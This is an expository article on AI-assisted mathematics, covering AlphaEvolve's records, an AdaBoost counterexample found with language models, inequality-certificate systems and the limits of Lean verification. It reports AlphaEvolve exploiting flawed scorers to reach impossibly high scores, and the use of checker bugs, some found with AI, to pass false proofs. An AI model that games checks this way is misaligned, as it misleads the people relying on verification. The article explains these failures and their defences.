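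Researchers once conjectured that the best constant was π/2 ≈ 1.571, but step functions with ten steps already gave a smaller ratio. The record was 1.5099 when Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve to reduce it to 1.5032. They tried the system on 67 problems, most of which took at most a few hours to set up. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the improvements were:

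| Quantity | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation constant C (smaller is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | at least 1.28 |
| How closely an autocorrelation can resemble a flat block (larger is better) | 0.8892 | 0.961 | at most 1 |
| Size squared, divided by n, of a set whose differences include 1 to n (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | at least 2.434 |
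| Balls that can touch an equal central ball in 11 dimensions (larger is better) | 592 | 593 | at most 868 |

Each AlphaEvolve result is a witness, while the limits in the last column come from proofs by other methods. Tao (2025) points out in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve can't show that a candidate is optimal, except in the few cases where a matching dual problem exists.

The flat-block problem shows that a short search can be misleading. AlphaEvolve's first quick run reached 0.8962. Other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, so Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for several more hours. It found a function with 50,000 steps that gives 0.961.

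AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to any major open conjecture. Tao suggests that the conjectures may be true, or that AlphaEvolve may have tried only the obvious constructions, which earlier researchers had already tried without reporting their failures. In the second case, the probability p that the search would find a counterexample was low, and its failure adds little to what mathematicians already knew.

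### When the search exploits the scorer

The team's first problem was another autocorrelation inequality, for which AlphaEvolve could propose any function. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and received impossibly high scores. A program that samples a function on a grid can miss a narrow spike between grid points. An optimiser can also put spikes exactly on the grid points, which makes the integral look much larger than it is.

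Restricting the search to step functions with a fixed step width removes this weakness. The autocorrelation is then made up of straight segments and can change slope only at multiples of the step width. A program can therefore compute the autocorrelation's maximum or minimum exactly from finitely many sums, as in the 16/9 example.

The first scorer for a geometry problem had a similar weakness. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many vertices at almost the same point. Six vertices are enough. They can be placed on the circumscribed circle of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, with two vertices within 10⁻¹⁰ of each corner. Each vertex is then at distance 1, to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, from the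 four vertices near the other two corners. A scorer with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would accept this polygon as a counterexample, although the distances are not all equal.

Georgiev and colleagues changed the scorer to divide the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Moving the paired vertices closer together then makes the score worse, because halving the gap at best halves the error but divides the squared side length by four. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at nearly the same distance, but it found none in which every vertex has four.

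Tao recommends scoring with exact or interval arithmetic and assuming the worst case whenever a measurement is uncertain. The team used this approach for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve represents the movement as a list of positions, and the sofa might cut through a wall between two of them. The scorer therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this proved a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The new sofa's actual volume is probably about 1.84, so the conservative scorer understated it by only about 2%.

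Interval arithmetic is less useful when a problem requires exact equality. It can show that two distances differ by less than 10⁻²⁰, but not that they are equal. Researchers then need exact formulas or a theorem that an exact solution exists near a good enough approximation. Georgiev and colleagues used such an argument for the 593 touching balls.

### The AdaBoost counterexample

Some claims are hard to test with any scorer, because no finite run of the computation can settle them. One such claim is about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm that combines simple classification rules into a more accurate one. AdaBoost gives each training example a weight. At each step, it picks the rule with the largest edge r, which is the total weight of the examples the rule classifies correctly minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. It then divides the weights of the correctly classified examples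 by 1 + r and those of the misclassified examples by 1 − r, so the misclassified examples count for more at the next step.

Suppose there are three training examples and three rules, and each rule is wrong about a different example. AdaBoost, starting from equal weights on the examples, soon settles into a three-step cycle in which the weights are always close to 0.500, 0.309 and 0.191, and only their order changes. In 2012, Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether the weights always converge to a finite cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) proved that they do not always do so, using a counterexample with eight rules and 2,500 equally weighted training examples at the start.

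Wang used GPT-5.4 Pro to attempt proofs and Claude Opus 4.6 to read the attempts in fresh conversations and suggest new directions. The early attempts to prove convergence failed. Claude's fifth summary proposed combining two systems that approach a cycle at incompatible rates. When told to pursue a disproof along these lines, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction. This took about two weeks and more than a hundred queries, and checking the result took people over a month. Later conversations with newer models reduced the number of training examples from 10³⁰ to 2,500.

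The construction combines a system A, with four examples and four rules, and a system B, with five examples and four rules. Each example in the combined problem is a pair with one member from each system, which gives 20 pairs. A rule from A depends only on the first member of the pair, and a rule from B only on the second, so each step of AdaBoost updates one system and leaves the other unchanged.

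Near the cycle, updates come in bursts of five. Each burst multiplies the active system's distance from the cycle by about 0.3074 for A and 0.4515 for B. AdaBoost always updates the system with the larger edge, which is the one farther from the cycle, so the two distances stay comparable. This requires A to receive about 40.3% of the bursts, since 0.3074 to the power 0.403 and 0.4515 to the power 0.597 are both about 0.62.

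If the weights converged to a finite cycle, the order of the bursts would eventually repeat, and A's share would be a ratio of whole numbers. Wang proves that the share is irrational. Calculating its decimals could not show this, because some fraction matches any finite number of them. Simulation would not help either, because after about 400 updates the distances from the cycle are near 10⁻¹⁶, and rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic would determine which system goes next.

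The proof uses exact algebra instead. If the share were a fraction, some positive whole-number power of A's factor would equal some positive whole-number power of B's. Both factors are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so each has an algebraic norm, a fraction computed from all the roots of its polynomial. Raising a number to a power raises its norm to the same power. A's factor has norm 1/2 and B's has norm 1, so the two powers could be equal only if a positive power of 1/2 were 1, which is impossible.

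A program then shows that AdaBoost gets close enough to the cycle for this argument to apply. It runs the first 140 updates on the 20 pairs in exact fractions, then uses exact interval arithmetic to check how the updates behave throughout a small region around the cycle. All the starting weights are multiples of 1/2,500, so replacing each pair with the right number of identical training examples (seven for a pair of weight 7/2,500) gives every example the same starting weight.

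### Systems that prove a given inequality

Other systems start from a given inequality and look for a certificate. IneqAgent (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with three exact methods for polynomials. The model rewrites the problem or proposes intermediate lemmas until one of the methods applies, and Lean checks the complete proof against the original statement.

One method looks for sums of squares with a semidefinite program and converts the solver's decimals into exact fractions. Another orders the variables and replaces them with their differences. For example, to prove x³ + y³ ≥ x²y + xy² for nonnegative x and y, it assumes x ≥ y and substitutes x = y + t, where t ≥ 0. The left side minus the right side becomes t³ + 2t²y, which has no negative coefficients. The case where y is larger is the same with the letters swapped.

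The third method writes a polynomial on a box as a combination of Bernstein polynomials, which are never negative there. If all the coefficients are nonnegative, the polynomial is nonnegative on the box. For 1/4 − x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, the coefficients can't all be nonnegative because the polynomial is 0 at x = 1/2, where every Bernstein polynomial is positive. Splitting the interval at 1/2 solves the problem. On the left half, with x = y/2, the polynomial becomes (1 − y)²/4, which is a single Bernstein polynomial with coefficient 1/4.

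IneqAgent proved 175 of 186 benchmark problems, or 94%. It also proved new results about matrices, including Merris's conjecture in dimension four.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to moving systems such as robots. A barrier certificate is a function that is nonnegative at every starting point, negative at every unsafe point, and increasing wherever it equals 0. The system can then never reach an unsafe point. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a way to control the system.

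LLM2Cert first tests a proposal at sample points. Passing this test doesn't prove the proposal correct, so LLM2Cert then uses SMT solvers, which either find a counterexample to a logical statement or prove that none exists. In the example, the solvers proved three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which contains a cosine. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that the certificate increases at a rate of at least 0.3 wherever it is 0.

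LLM2Cert succeeded on 81 of 105 problems, or 77%. SMT solvers alone could not complete the verification for 22 of these. Cao and colleagues fix the definitions and theorem before the model starts writing the Lean proof, so the model can't make the task easier by changing the statement.

The user of either system has to supply the constant in an inequality, perhaps from a search, because neither system finds the best one. A failed proof attempt does not show that the inequality is false. The exact methods in IneqAgent handle only polynomials. A bound on KL divergence contains logarithms, so the language model would first have to reduce it to polynomial inequalities.

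Sums of squares also cannot represent every polynomial that is never negative, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Multiplying this polynomial by x² + y² + 1 gives a sum of squares, so a system that can rewrite the goal may still succeed. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (Zuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a language model guess an approximate sum of squares and then corrects it to an exact one. The system handled problems with up to ten variables but can prove only inequalities that hold for all real values of the variables.

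### Is the formal statement proved?

A successful Lean check means that the conclusion in the code follows from the assumptions in the code. Xena lists four questions to ask before relying on such a check. The first two are whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The second can be hard to answer. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The proof compiled on a machine that Anthropic then provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

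A Lean file can compile without a complete proof, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof and only issues a warning (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*). Reviewers therefore also check for such placeholders and for assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.

A bug in the checker is harder to notice. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof, mishandled certain nested data types, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited this bug. The exploit also worked against Comparator, the tool designed to withstand deliberate deception. Lean (2026) released a fix on July 28, the day Kiran Gopinathan identified the cause.

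One safeguard against such bugs is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and notes that disagreements between them can expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone. But Openwall (2026) reports that nanoda, one of the Rust versions, also accepted the Collatz proof. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar had combined that bug with a separate one in nanoda, which its developers have since fixed.

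Independent checkers are therefore better protection against accidents than against a determined attacker. An ordinary mistake in a proof is unlikely to pass two programs with unrelated bugs, but someone trying to deceive both can look for a bug in each. AI systems make such bugs easier to find. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening".

Developers can use the same systems to find bugs first. Lean (2026) fixed three more kernel bugs in September after AI systems had tried to break it. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.6 to find a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts strings of text. They then used the flaw to make Lean show check marks beside a meaningless proof.

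Inspection has also helped so far. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including an AI model, could see that it was cheating. The post bets that a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. The false proofs all relied on deliberate exploits, so none of these cases suggests that an ordinary Lean proof is likely to be wrong.

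### Does it say what the author meant?

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal theorem is the one its author intended. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code released with a paper always verified its main theorem.

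People usually address this by writing the formal statement themselves, or at least reading it carefully. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They practised by asking a language model for two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to find the error. For the natural latents theorem, someone had formalised the statement by hand before the proof appeared, and that version served as an independent check.

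Some statements are too long to check with a quick reading. The formal classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of its 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is its proof, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false. This reasoning fails for an upper bound, because a mistaken definition may make the statement weaker and easier to prove.

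### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

A paper's proof can be faulty even if Lean has verified the theorem it states. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

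They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper sums 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs k of whole numbers. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. About 2πr pairs lie at a distance near r from the origin, so their terms add up to roughly 2π/r², and the sum with a third power also converges. The paper's stronger bound is plausible, but the Lean theorem does not prove it. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

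Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not say that the paper's proof is wrong, but they object to treating the Lean check as a review of the paper. Their objection matters to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate bound, because the constant or condition in the paper may differ from the verified one.

They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular paper with a particular body of code. Language models can help. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to point out each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies, which Bastounis and colleagues then analysed by hand.

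*Unit* (2026) presents a new proof checker and, in response to their paper, a way to make the comparison easier. Each concept in the prose corresponds to one named definition in the code, and each lemma to one declaration. Where the prose cites Lemma L, the checker can confirm that the formal proof uses L at that point. A reader still has to decide whether the formal version of L means the same as the one in the paper.
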